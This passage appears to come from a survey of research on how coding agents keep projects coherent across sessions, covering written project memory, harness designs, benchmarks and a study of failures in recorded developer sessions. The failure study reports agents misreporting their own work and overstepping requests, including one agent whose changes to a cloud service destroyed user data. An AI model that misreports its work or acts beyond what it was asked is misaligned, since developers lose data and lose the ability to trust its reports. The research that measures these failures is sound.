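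The project began with an instruction file of about 100 lines. Vasilopoulos added documents mostly where agents kept failing or needed the same explanation again, and ended up with three layers.

| Layer | Size | When an agent gets it | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Constitution" | About 660 lines | In every session | Conventions, build commands, known mistakes, and which specialist to call |
| 19 specialist agents | About 9,300 lines | When a task touches their area | Instructions, plus detailed knowledge of one part of the program |
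| 34 specification documents | About 16,250 lines, including the search tool | When an agent looks them up | How each subsystem works and how it tends to break |

Together they were almost a quarter as long as the code. Upkeep took one to two hours a week.

Vasilopoulos measured how large this record grew and found that the agents queried its documents 1,478 times across 218 sessions. The paper doesn't compare error rates with and without the documents, so its evidence that they helped comes from four case studies.

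One concerns a rule for how the game saves progress. Permanent data belongs on disk, and temporary data stays in memory while a player moves between levels. If an agent mixes them up, a temporary bonus can become permanent or a player can lose gold. A 283-line document explaining the rule came up in 74 sessions over four weeks, and Vasilopoulos reports no bugs in saving. But only five later features touched saved data, so this was closer to five tests of the document than 74. The agents could also copy the pattern from working code instead of relying on the document.

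Another document came out of a failure in the game's shop, which sent all its network messages by a fast method that can lose some of them. When a message about closing the shop was lost, the shop stayed on a player's screen. Sending every message reliably fixed this but used too much bandwidth for cursor positions, which the game sends 60 times a second. After several manual corrections, Vasilopoulos had the agent's instructions written down: send openings and closings reliably, and cursor positions by the fast method. The agent got this right on the first attempt in the next similar feature, a selection dial. A project's memory should have this effect, but this is only one case, and the agent could also have used the corrected shop as a model.

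A third rule was that every player's computer must calculate the same outcome for the same shot. A change to the game's clocks, spread over 12 files, broke this rule despite the written knowledge. The debugging session filled its context window five times and made 84 edits. After five failed attempts, Vasilopoulos narrowed down the fault by reading logs. The networking specialist, whose 915-line file explained the theory, then found three faults and solved the problem by advising that a shared count of shots replace time in the calculation. Vasilopoulos doesn't say whether an agent had consulted the specialist before changing the clocks.

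### Documents that mislead

The system failed mainly when its specifications were out of date. In one case, a document on combat still described character statistics that the project had replaced, so an agent that followed it calculated damage through the old code. The result looked correct until testing in the same session exposed the error, and Vasilopoulos had to find the cause by hand. This happened at least twice, with different documents.

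The paper's sample document may contain another leftover. It gives the new formula for a shot, which doesn't use time, but still lists a synchronized clock among the conditions for getting the right answer. The clock may matter elsewhere in the combat code. If it doesn't, a later agent could read that line and put time back into the formula.

Vasilopoulos wrote a script that runs at the start of each session and warns the agent if recent commits changed a subsystem's code but not its document. In the mail program, the script could have warned the agent in session 2 that the server had changed since the list of codes was last updated. But the script can't check whether a document is correct, and an agent may ignore the warning.

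A missing document did less harm than an outdated one, as in Mohammadi and colleagues' experiments. Before changing how the game handles equipment, an agent searched for a description of the item-drop system and found nothing, so it began the session by reading about ten source files and writing the description itself.

*Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* reports that the agent, mainly Claude Opus 4.5, often didn't open its instruction file or soon forgot it, and needed reminders in the chat.

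### From documents to checks

A later study suggests that better models don't remove the problem of outdated documents. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) logged 118 agent failures in a personal repository of notes and scripts, almost all over six weeks in September and October. Outdated documentation accounted for 48, though audits on a single day found 35 of those. Each new automatic check stopped one kind of outdated statement, but another kind appeared within nine days.

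Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then recreated five past failures with and without the fixes, using Claude Sonnet 5.5. In one task, the agent had to add a new "skill", a file of instructions for a particular job. In all three runs without a check, it left at least one outdated total in the documentation. When a check blocked the commit and printed the correct number, the agent fixed every total in both runs it completed. The agent no longer needed another of the fixes, a written rule telling it to look for the newest decision in a log before quoting one. It did so in all six runs, with or without the rule.

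These are tiny samples from a repository that is mostly text, but they fit Anthropic's finding, made when it shortened Claude Code's system prompt, that newer models need less general advice. That finding doesn't apply to a total that changes with every new skill, and deleting the extra copies of the total would work even better than checking them.

*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo et al., 2026) reports a similar move from instructions to checks on a much larger program. One author, an experienced engineer, spent 12 weeks directing Claude to build a system that makes documents accessible to disabled people. The system reached 420,000 lines, and the engineer read almost none of them. At first, a group of agents audited the code against written briefs that described its structural rules. Then the code became too large for an agent to read at once. Auditing one part at a time was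 expensive and gave inconsistent results, and violations built up.

The engineer replaced the audits with a machine-readable catalogue of the program's components and with deterministic checks. The checks eventually included compiler-enforced lists of allowed values and 577 analyses written for this project. The tests, checks, documents and tools came to 1.16 million lines, 2.75 times as many as the product.

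The harness also looked up the rules that applied to the files an agent was about to change and added them to the agent's instructions, so the agent didn't have to know to look for them. Someone still had to notice each recurring failure and write a rule for it. When the engineer used the same methods on two smaller projects, early progress was faster, but new kinds of failure appeared.

### Removing an invariant from 189 files

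In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, Abenhaïm (2026) had an agent remove a rule that much of a program relied on, whereas the projects described so far tried to preserve their rules. The program is a coding agent with 717,725 lines of TypeScript in 3,648 files. The rule was that the panel showing a request would stay open until the request finished. Abenhaïm wanted users to be able to close the panel, let the work continue, and reopen it without losing or repeating any text.

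The difficulty was finding all the code that depended on the old rule. In Mohammadi and colleagues' formula, nobody had a list of $C$, the facts with which the change had to agree. Abenhaïm used GPT-5.6 Sol and built up that list through many separate sessions:

1. The agent studied the code and wrote a specification that covered 110 files.
2. In each of 14 further sessions, it compared the specification with the code and corrected it. These sessions made about 85 corrections and raised the number of files to 160. The last one found nothing, and Abenhaïm froze the specification.
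3. The agent wrote the code in just under two and a half hours. Another session fixed the compilation, type and test errors in under an hour.
4. In 17 more sessions, it compared the code with the frozen specification and made 116 corrections. Abenhaïm stopped after two sessions in a row had found nothing.

The work took three days and cost $2,430. Nobody reviewed the code, and Abenhaïm did not try the program by hand until after the last of these sessions. Closing and reopening a panel worked. The existing unit tests showed no regressions, and about 30 later sessions of use revealed no bugs.

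The agent refused to make the whole change at once, because stopping partway would have left the program broken. It proposed ten steps, and Abenhaïm had it use three. The lists of corrections for five of the early sessions were lost to a technical problem, so the correction counts for those sessions are estimates. The finished change touched 189 files, 29 more than the frozen specification planned. The first specification therefore named at most 58% of the files that eventually changed, although some of the extra files may have needed only incidental edits.

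The process also probably didn't converge in the sense of running out of defects. The number of corrections didn't fall steadily. The last four sessions on the specification found 7, 9, 8 and 0 defects. In the code checks, the fifth session found only two defects, but the next three found 28. Earlier corrections may have introduced some of those, but the count probably also depended on how thorough each session was.

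In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's audits, three Claude models missed the same 12 of 47 known stale statements in all nine runs, which shows that sessions can agree nothing is wrong because they miss the same errors. Abenhaïm's frozen specification gave the checking sessions a fixed standard for the code, but the same model had written it, and code that matched a mistaken specification would have passed.

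In the specification, the agent also settled questions that the request had left open, such as the order in which the program should start the panel, replay old text and show new text when a user reopens a panel. In the discussion of *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, a reader asked how Abenhaïm knew that the agent had chosen correctly. "I don't," Abenhaïm replied, adding that the task was too complicated to judge and that the evidence was working software.

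A serious mistake in handling the panel would probably have shown up in 30 sessions of use, though a rare timing fault might not have. The case shows that an agent can carry a change across dozens of sessions when every session uses the same detailed document. But it is a single success with no comparison, the code is closed, and the person who reported it has a company that distributes the agent.

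### How supervision affects the evidence

A supervisor's corrections can make agents look more coherent than they are. *Building a Process-Modeling Tool using Agentic AI* (2026) classifies 317 human messages from 18 sessions on one project. About a third asked for fixes, more than twice as many as asked for new features. Nearly a tenth involved keeping different parts of the program consistent. We can't tell from the finished tool how much of that repair the agents would have done on their own.

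*Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a 21,000-line program written entirely by Claude, points out that a project's commit history leaves out mistakes that someone caught and fixed during a session. Vasilopoulos's project had 148 commits for 283 sessions, so a lot of failed work could have disappeared before anyone committed it. The reports of "no bugs" therefore describe agents and a person working together.

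Supervisors can also cause incoherence. The developer with two sets of role names had an agent build the server's half of a feature in one session, then forgot to ask for it to be connected to the screen in another. This happened five times with the same feature. A person may also have introduced the words "staff" and "leader" in a request. An agent that kept its own list of unfinished connections might have done better than one that relied on its user's memory.

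These accounts mostly describe projects that the writers chose, directed and judged themselves, and people are more likely to write up a project that ended well or taught them something. Vasilopoulos also became a better developer during the project, and acknowledges that the paper can't separate this from the effect of the documents. Measuring how much the documents contribute would take controlled tests in which agents attempt the same work with and without them.

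## StateHarness and other tests of written project memory

Vasilopoulos's specification documents and Anthropic's progress files came from working projects, and nobody repeated the work without them. Several experiments have since given agents the same tasks with and without a written record. Most found small gains. The large gains came when the record held a fact or rule that the agent could not reliably get any other way.

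### Rules spread over many sessions

*From Tools to Teammates* (Rakotonirina, Hamdy and colleagues, 2025) introduced MemoryCode, an early test made up of 360 simulated conversations between a mentor and a newly hired programmer, each 1 to 100 sessions long. The mentor mixes coding rules with talk about holidays, office software and meetings. In one session the mentor might say that every function name must start with `g_`, and in a later one change the prefix to `h_`. The model then has to write a short piece of code that follows the current rules.

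GPT-4o scored 94% when given a single rule on its own. With equally simple rules, it scored 79% on short histories and 30% on long ones. By 100 sessions, every model tested had fallen to about 10%.

The model received the whole history in one prompt, and even the longest history (63,000 tokens) fitted in the context window, so no information was missing. When Rakotonirina and colleagues gave Cohere's Command R+ only the chain of rules, without the irrelevant talk, it did only slightly better. The more often a rule had changed, the less likely the models were to follow its latest version. Their main difficulty was working out which rules still applied.

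GPT-4o is now several generations old. In an August 2026 experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues stated 16 rules once and then gave an agent up to 96 unrelated tasks, one at a time. In all seven trials, the agent followed every rule to the end without rereading them, as its context grew to about 140,000 tokens. But the rules never changed, so the experiment doesn't retest the hardest part of MemoryCode.

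### Missing facts and distant facts

The same study tested whether an agent fails because a fact is far away or because it is absent. Each task had eight groups of Python files, and each group depended on a secret number stored in one file. Each group had four tests that the agent could not see. The researchers removed some of the numbers and changed nothing else.

| Numbers removed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
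|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed out of 32 (median of six trials) | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

Each missing number caused exactly the four tests that depended on it to fail. When a number was available, its distance from the instruction that used it made no difference, even at 200,000 characters for a model without tools.

The pattern is neat partly because the design made the eight groups independent of one another. In a real program, one wrong message code can break everything that uses it. The finding about distance also covers only facts that stayed in the context, since no run was long enough for compaction to remove any.

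Using more tokens did not make up for missing facts. Token use varied almost 13-fold among setups that passed every test, but when the researchers removed half of the eight numbers, every setup passed only about half the tests. A harness could intervene if the agent reported the missing numbers. With all eight removed, Claude Opus said it was blocked in all eight trials, Claude Sonnet in two of eight, and GPT-5 in Codex in none.

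Mohammadi and colleagues could not extend the account to real repositories. They measured how much of the related code an agent had read shortly before an edit, but this measure predicted success on SWE-bench Verified no better than chance. The models may already have known those projects from training, or links between files may be a poor guide to the facts a repair needs.

### How StateHarness keeps its records

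If availability matters most, a harness should keep showing the agent the relevant facts as the code changes. *StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tried this with an addition to Claude Code that maintains four records.

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Task state | The first observations, the environment, and one line on the current problem and the agent's hypothesis |
| Event log | Changes, test results, decisions and rejected assumptions, with reasons |
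| Relation notes | Callers, tests, documents and settings that must stay consistent with a change |
| Procedure guidance | Procedures that have failed, and whether to use, double-check or avoid them |

The agent writes the records itself. After every three edits or three test runs, the harness reminds it to update them, but it sends no more than two edit reminders. The harness uses fixed rules to copy the current problem, recent events and any warnings into a short working brief, so no model has to summarise the history. Older entries drop out of the brief but stay in the log. If the agent ignores the brief for 25 tool calls, the harness sends it again.

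The harness also searches for code that a change may affect and lists possible callers, tests and documents. It does this when the agent changes a function's signature (its name and arguments), deletes a source file, or replaces a file in a way that alters or removes definitions. The agent has to inspect the listed items, decide which matter and record what it did about each.

Finally, the harness checks for signs of trouble, such as three reads of the same file without an edit. When there are enough signs, a separate diagnostic session reads the full event log and adds up to three warnings to the brief. This session doesn't receive the relation notes, so it could miss an unchecked caller that the agent recorded only there.

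In the mail program, the search would probably have prevented the swapped arguments. Reversing the order in `expire(message, days)` changes the function's signature, so the design notes should have appeared on the list along with the callers. The search would have missed the clash over code 7, because adding a new command doesn't change an existing signature, and it would also have missed the import that skips the log.

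### Results with Claude Sonnet 5

Zou and colleagues tested StateHarness on tasks from *RefactorBench* (2025) joined into chains within each repository, five long command-line tasks from Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench (LHTB), and 37 chains of related bugs from ChainSWE. *RefactorBench* has 100 tasks that each require restructuring code across several files. Agents originally solved 22% of them, and a human developer in a hurry solved 87%. Giving an agent an explicit record of its past actions raised its score by 43.9%.

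All the runs used Claude Sonnet 5. On two benchmarks, the researchers also ran LongHorizon-Harness, in which a manager sets one subtask at a time, an executor carries it out in a fresh context, and an auditor inspects the result.

| Measure | Claude Code | StateHarness | LongHorizon-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefactorBench tasks completed | 77.9% | 81.4% | Not tested |
| RefactorBench chains completed | 29.4% | 35.3% | Not tested |
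| RefactorBench checks on the requested change | 94.6% | 95.9% | Not tested |
| RefactorBench cleanup checks | 87.0% | 95.4% | Not tested |
| LHTB mean reward | 0.427 | 0.576 | 0.525 |
| ChainSWE bugs fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| ChainSWE regressions | 16 | 23 | 47 |
| ChainSWE residual debt | 60 | 43 | 69 |
| Average time on ChainSWE | 300 seconds | 383 seconds | 2,214 seconds |

The cleanup checks come closest to measuring coherence. They test whether the agent also updated the imports, calls and documentation that depended on the requested change. Scores rose from 82.7% to 94.4% for imports and from 90.9% to 100% for documentation, but stayed at 93.3% for calls.

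The gain in completed chains is much less secure. The percentages fit 5 and 6 chains out of 17, so the whole difference may be one chain. The task rates fit 67 and 70 out of 86. If those counts are right, an average chain had about five tasks, and a constant success rate per task would give

$$0.779^5 \approx 0.29 \qquad 0.814^5 \approx 0.36$$

These almost exactly match the observed chain rates of 29.4% and 35.3%, so a slightly better chance of success on each task is enough to explain the improvement, without any special benefit late in a chain. There is also no sign that plain Claude Code got worse as the chain went on, though chains of unequal length could hide a modest decline.

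The ChainSWE rates are consistent with 40 and 45 bugs out of 114. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Renor (2026) ran the same coding tasks twice with a small Gemma 4 model, and about one outcome in five changed. If Sonnet 5 varies as much, about 23 of the 114 results would change in a rerun with the same harness, so a net difference of five would be unremarkable. Renor also tested memory by showing the agent its latest finding again on 98 tasks, and found no measurable effect.

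The regression counts are even less reliable. In one chain, plain Claude Code broke ten tests with a single patch, which could account for most of its 16 regressions. With StateHarness, the agent avoided that mistake because it was instructed to rerun the tests for the files it had modified, saw a failure, and narrowed its repair. The extra test run was mostly responsible for that difference, and an agent could do it without any notes.

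Residual debt counts the inconsistencies left at the end, including outdated callers and documents, plus any remaining regressions. If each regression counts as one item, the other items fell from 44 to 20, a bigger improvement than the total shows. StateHarness can also lose points for outdated entries in its own records, which plain Claude Code doesn't keep.

StateHarness took 28% longer than Claude Code on ChainSWE and 38% longer on RefactorBench. Its recorded token use was 42% and 29% higher, respectively. The true increase in token use is probably larger, because the counts don't fully include the diagnostic sessions.

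Written notes can keep a problem visible, but they don't ensure that the agent fixes it. In one LHTB task, the agent recorded that its compression figures missed their targets, then stopped without fixing them. In another, it recorded that its tests covered only 85.9% of the code's branches, short of the required 90%, and kept working until they covered 98.6%.

### What a single session can show

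For each ChainSWE chain, Zou and colleagues put all the bugs into one request and had the agent fix them in one continuous session. With plain Claude Code, an average run took five minutes and 75 tool calls, so it probably never filled the context window. StateHarness had little lost information to restore. Its notes mostly repeated facts the agent still had, while its search and reminders prompted more checking. The experiment did not test whether a new session could take over from StateHarness's records.

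LongHorizon-Harness hands work to fresh contexts, and it fixed fewer bugs than plain Claude Code while taking seven times as long. Its executors may have lost useful knowledge at each handover, but the manager and auditor could also have caused problems. But *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports that the design raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's pass rate from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, which tests work across several kinds of interface.

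*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison, which SlopCodeBench and SWE-Milestone lack. It gave agents 100 chains of real bugs, nearly all of them three bugs long, and revealed one bug at a time. It ran each chain in three ways. In the first, the agent always started from the human developers' correct earlier fixes. In the second, it built on its own earlier fixes but began a new session for each bug. In the third, it also built on its own fixes but kept the full conversation from the earlier bugs.

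| Model | Earlier fixes | Conversation | First bug solved | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Developers' | New | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Agent's own | New | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Agent's own | Kept | 61.9% | 44.7% | 37.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Developers' | New | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent's own | New | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
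| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent's own | Kept | 60.5% | 39.0% | 25.0% |

Across seven models, agents solved 58.9% of bugs when they started from the developers' fixes and 36.5% when they built on their own fixes in new sessions. Keeping the conversation raised the second figure only to 36.9%. GPT-5.5 was the exception, gaining an average of 4.6 percentage points.

Agents solved every bug in 20.0% of chains with the developers' fixes and in 17.0% with their own, a much smaller drop than for single bugs. When every fix in a chain is right, each new session starts from working code, and the loss of the old conversation seems to do little harm. Most of the harm occurs in chains that already contain a mistake, as Cuadron and Gupta also found.

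Jin and colleagues took later bugs that an agent had failed to fix when building on its own code, and found that it could fix 48% of them when it started from the developers' code. Some of that difference will be chance variation between runs. Where they could trace a failure to one file, an earlier fix had usually changed too little. In one project, the developers had changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report, and a later test needed the changes to the other three. A record of the earlier session would not have contained the missing changes, because nobody had told the agent they were necessary.

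When the harness kept each session's full history, the agent performed 33% worse on its own code than on the developers' code. Replacing older messages with summaries increased the drop to 40%. The chains are too short to show what happens after dozens of sessions, and the models tested are older than Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Stale, wrong and unread notes

Mohammadi and colleagues found that an outdated convention file is worse than none. They tested agents on small coding choices, such as whether to store money as whole cents or as decimal fractions, where existing code in the repository showed the better choice. Agents made the better choice every time when the convention file agreed with the code, 33% of the time when there was no file, and never when the file required the worse choice. There were ten trials in each condition and more than 3,000 choices in all.

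Automatic retrieval can return outdated values in the same way, because an old note may match a question as well as its replacement does. *PROJECTMEM* cites a test on 130 changes from real GitHub fixes, in which ordinary retrieval returned the old value in 36% to 38% of cases where it had to answer. A system called MemStrata brought this rate close to zero by retiring an old value whenever a new one arrived for the same item. In the mail program, that would stop an old code for "delete" from competing with the current one, provided someone had recorded the change.

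An agent's own experience can go out of date too. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents succeeded only 46% of the time when a tool had changed since they completed an earlier task with it. Success rose to 88% when the researchers replaced that experience with a written example in which the agent read the stored result back to check it, but only to 58% when the example didn't include the check. Agents shown the check read back after 84% of first writes instead of 30%. The tasks involved actions such as scheduling an event and were not clearly coding, but a record of how to verify a result can probably stay useful in coding too after the details have changed.

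Correct notes can mislead an agent when it applies them to the wrong problem. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solve earlier tasks from a repository while one of five memory systems took notes. A new session then used those notes on a later task. On 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory, the researchers traced 115 failures to the notes, about 3% of the runs on those tasks. Most often, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong component, sometimes after it had already found the right file.

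Other notes have no effect because the agent never opens them. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes an agent that had four relevant notes, working tools for reading them and instructions to do so, but made no memory calls in 114 turns. When the harness inserted the notes into the conversation, agents used them and sometimes replaced outdated ones. The experiment doesn't show whether the notes improve the code, because all 12 graded runs passed their tests whether or not the harness inserted the notes.

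### Which kinds of memory help

The clearest benefit comes from recording a decision that the code doesn't show, like the approved login module in Muku's experiment. Such notes have to keep exact details, so *CoReMem* (2026) requires the agent to end each session by writing a handover that copies file paths, commands and test names word for word, without inventing any.

General experience from earlier tasks helps much less. Chen and colleagues chose 133 tasks that the agent had failed at least twice in three attempts. In new runs, it solved 35.3% of them without memory and 42.6% with the best memory system. The notes mainly helped it make better edits within the right files and rarely led it to more of those files.

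*REM* (2026) tested the timing of notes with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 99 tasks. The agent received a short document at the start and a detailed record of a related repair only after its first failed test. It solved 27.6% of the tasks, against 24.9% without memory. It solved 26 tasks in both the worst REM run and the best run without memory, so the gain could be chance. The 17% reduction in token use is more convincing. Simply giving the agent a summary did not help, as it solved 23 tasks in both the "wrong summary" and "oracle summary" conditions.

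| Memory | Without it | With it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recorded decision (Muku) | Right module in 0 of 5 trials | 5 of 5 | Writing one note |
| Correct convention file (Mohammadi and colleagues) | Better choice 33% of the time | 100% | Keeping it up to date |
| Best of five memory systems (Chen and colleagues) | 35.3% of hard tasks | 42.6% | About the same number of steps |
| Full records of earlier tasks (Chen and colleagues) | 35.3% of hard tasks | At most 39.6% | Far more input, but a third fewer steps |
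| Notes timed to a failure (*REM*) | 24.9% of tasks | 27.6% | 17% fewer tokens |
| Records, search and reminders (Zou and colleagues) | 35.1% of bugs | 39.5% | 28% more time |

The full records saved steps because they preserved details missing from the memory systems' notes, such as failed attempts and the order in which the agent inspected the code. But they used 16 to 33 million input tokens per hard task, compared with about six million for the memory systems. Chen and colleagues' figures cover only the new task and exclude the tokens used to build the memory, so a project that rarely returns to the same area of code might use more tokens building the memory than it saves.

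## Failures in 20,574 recorded sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, first published in May 2026) covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public code repositories, a much wider range of work than the accounts of single projects. The researchers searched the logs for moments when a developer told the agent that it had gone wrong, and sorted 16,118 of these episodes by what happened and why.

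### Where the sessions came from

The logs come from two tools that save conversations with coding agents. SpecStory, which stores them as text files in the project, supplied 14,789 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, mostly with agents built into a code editor. The other 5,785 come from the dataset described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The developers in that dataset ran agents from the command line between January and April 2026 and agreed to publish the logs.

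Most sessions were short, with a median of three developer messages in an editor and five at the command line, so the data mainly show people working closely with an agent rather than agents working alone for days. SpecStory's logs don't record which model was used, but every session took place before Claude Opus 4.8 was released.

### From complaints to labels

GPT-5.4 did most of the reading. It first listed the episodes in each session in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant. An episode counted only if the developer objected in the conversation, so the study has no record of problems where the developer quietly fixed the code or gave up.

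In a second pass, GPT-5.4 checked whether the quoted messages supported each claim and rejected 46% of the 29,896 candidates. The most common fault was a claim that the agent had failed to do something it might have done outside the visible log. GPT-5.4 then labelled the remaining episodes by symptom, cause, damage and resolution.

Human checks suggest that the episodes are mostly real but that the causes assigned to them are less reliable. Two annotators judged 93% of 200 sampled episodes to be genuine. In a sample of 100, the cause GPT-5.4 assigned matched the annotators' final answer 72% of the time, and the annotators had initially agreed with each other on only 65%. Claude Opus 4.8 found a similar number of episodes when it repeated the process on 500 sessions, but when both models labelled the same episodes, they chose the same cause only 60% of the time.

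### What developers complained about

The most common complaint, in 38.3% of episodes, was that the agent broke an explicit rule, for example by asking for confirmation after the developer had told it not to. Agents also misread what the developer wanted (27.0%), misreported their own work (22.6%), wrote faulty code (17.8%), misdiagnosed the problem (11.6%), did more than the developer had asked (10.2%) or ran malformed commands (2.9%). The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode could fall into several categories.

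In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only time or trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to undo. In one, according to the developer, the agent's changes to a cloud service destroyed user data, and its next changes would have done so again.

Agents corrected themselves without prompting in only 3% of the episodes with a visible resolution. This figure is biased low, because a mistake that an agent fixed before anyone objected would not normally have counted as an episode. It is therefore less alarming for unattended work than it appears.

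Complaints per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The share of complaints about faulty code and wrong diagnoses also fell, while the share about broken rules and inaccurate reports rose.

### Where an earlier session could be involved

Tang and colleagues sort the causes into seven categories. The last column below is an assessment, based on their definitions, of whether each category could include cross-session incoherence.

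| Cause | Share of episodes | Could an earlier session be involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear instruction not followed | 36.5% | Unlikely, because the developer gave the instruction in the same session |
| Cannot determine | 26.9% | Possibly, because the log shows the failure but not its source |
| Underspecified instruction | 15.4% | Possibly, if the developer left out a decision from an earlier session |
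| Premature action | 11.1% | Possibly, if the agent didn't read what an earlier session had written |
| Scope overreach | 9.5% | Unlikely, because the agent understood the request and went beyond it |
| Context loss | 4.3% | No, by definition |
| Default-driven override | 2.4% | Unlikely, because the agent's habits overrode a stated preference |

The "context loss" category covers only conflicts with something "established earlier in the conversation", so it leaves out cross-session incoherence, such as an agent contradicting last week's session. An agent that returns to a screen design the developer rejected an hour ago does fit the category, and one that lost a decision during compaction might too.

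The 4.3% is uncertain even as a measure of forgetting within a session. It amounts to about 690 episodes. If GPT-5.4 gave this label to just one in 50 of the episodes where it didn't apply, about 310 of the 690 would be mistakes.

Tang and colleagues compared neighbouring sessions in the same repository. When a session had at least one episode, the next session also did 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. A difficult project, or a developer who complains readily, would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show that one session caused trouble in the next. The researchers did not trace any decision from one session to another.

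Malformed commands were the most persistent symptom. Among neighbouring sessions that both had problems, these errors appeared at 4.1 times their usual rate when the previous session had them too. In one logged session, an agent joined two commands with `&&` in a version of PowerShell, a Windows command line, that doesn't accept it. The agent separated the commands once the developer reported the error. If nobody records the fix, the next session may well repeat the mistake. That loss between sessions would waste little time, because the error message appears at once.

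### Correct code that agents overwrote

In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied why agents fail after finding the right part of a program. They analysed 16,758 benchmark runs by seven models, including GPT-5, and compared the human developers' fix with the code that each agent read and changed.

On SWE-bench Verified, the five stronger models changed the right functions but got the fix wrong in 60% to 69% of their failures in two of the three harnesses. On PolyBench Verified, which covers four programming languages, the share in one of those harnesses was only 21% to 33%, because agents more often failed to find or read the right code.

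Kim and colleagues then examined 914 SWE-bench failures in which the agent had changed the right functions. They classified 39.7% as coherence collapse, meaning that the agent reached the right code and then lost its progress. In 266 of these runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times and none of the edits lasted. In another 97, it wrote something close to the developers' fix and later overwrote or damaged it. Five of those agents had written exactly the developers' fix.

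Agents overwrote nearly correct fixes no more often in long runs than in short ones, so forgetting caused by a filling context window is an unlikely explanation. Repeated failed edits were more common in longer runs, but stuck agents also run for longer. Every run dealt with a single bug in a single session, so session boundaries did not cause these failures. A harness that saved every version could have restored the five correct fixes, but it would have needed a way to recognise them.

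*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in 1,184 failed command-line runs by models from 2025. In 57.9% of them, the agent had access to the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it, or acted without checking. One agent tried to use `sudo`, which runs other commands with administrator rights, and got an error saying the command was not found. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder, and eventually created it in the wrong place.

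The median failed run lasted 27 steps, and the decisive mistake came at step 7. That is probably too early for a full context window to have caused the mistake in most of these runs.

MAST, a classification of failures that Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025, is based on about 1,600 runs by teams of agents on benchmark tasks. Its 14 kinds of failure include losing conversation history and failing to ask for clarification. The agents in each team worked together on one task, so MAST describes how information gets lost within a team, but not between sessions. The systems it covers are also too old for us to infer much about current agents from how often each failure occurred.

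### Code that never reaches a commit

Another way to look for failure is to measure how much of an agent's code developers keep. In the first release of SWE-chat, from April 2026, 44% of agent-written code survived into the developers' commits. In the September release, which has more than three times as many sessions, 59.4% did. Better models may explain some of the rise, but the sample also changed. It grew from 205 to 707 repositories, and the share of sessions using Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%.

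Baumann and colleagues replayed each agent's edits, marked the lines it wrote, and checked which of them appeared in the commit. For every 100 lines that agents wrote, the agents later replaced about 8. Developers deleted about 30 and rewrote about 3, which left 59 in the commit.

Many of the missing lines were removed for reasons other than failure. A developer may change their mind, ask for two designs and keep one, or have the agent add temporary lines to track down a bug. Replacing a working draft with a better one also lowers the survival figure. Code that a developer moves to another file can count as deleted, but this seems uncommon. In an audit of 100 deletions, the deleted code did not reappear in the commit in any form in 92 cases.

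Surviving code can also be wrong. When agents wrote nearly all of the committed code, 65% of their output survived, possibly because developers checked it less carefully. A security scanner found almost four times as many new weaknesses per line in those commits as in commits that people wrote themselves. In the mail program, the code on both sides of the conflict over code 7 would have counted as surviving.

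The 59.4% figure may also be too high, because the dataset excludes sessions whose output the developer abandoned completely. Baumann and colleagues could match only 47.7% of sessions clearly enough to include them in the calculation.

Tracking code for longer doesn't settle the matter. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 lines after developers had merged them. They tested whether people changed code from Devin, an autonomous agent, sooner than human code. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that people changed Devin's code sooner. Only three showed this when they accounted for lines in the same repository changing together.

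### Sorting the failures

The table below groups the main categories from these studies and from *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks. *SWE-Marathon* found signs of inadequate validation in 524 of 526 failures. This is less informative than it looks, because a run counts as a failure when it does not pass the final check, and better testing beforehand could have exposed almost any of these failures.

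Each percentage is a share of the failures in its own study. Tang and colleagues' column includes both symptoms and causes, so its figures don't sum to 100%. "Present" means available to the agent, including files it never opened.

| Kind of failure | Recorded sessions (Tang and colleagues) | Benchmark runs | MAST | The clash over code 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost information | Context loss (4.3%) | Not separated from ignored requirements (Zhao and colleagues) | Loss of conversation history | Session 1 left the new code out of the notes |
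| Information present but unused | Clear instruction not followed (36.5%), premature action (11.1%), default-driven override (2.4%) | Requirement ignored or forgotten (14.9%, Zhao and colleagues), nearly correct fix overwritten (10.6%, Kim and colleagues) | Ignoring another agent's input | Session 2 could have read the server's code |
| Faulty reasoning | Wrong diagnosis (11.6%), scope overreach (9.5%) | False premise (30.7%, Zhao and colleagues), wrong logic in the right place (33.0%) and repeated failed edits (29.1%, both Kim and colleagues) | Mismatch between reasoning and action | Session 2 assumed that the list was complete |
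| Weak checking | Inaccurate self-reporting (22.6%) | Inadequate validation (99.6%, *SWE-Marathon*) | Missing or incomplete verification | Each session tested only its own half |
| Unclear requests | Underspecified instruction (15.4%) | No category (Kim and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues) | Failure to ask for clarification | Does not apply |

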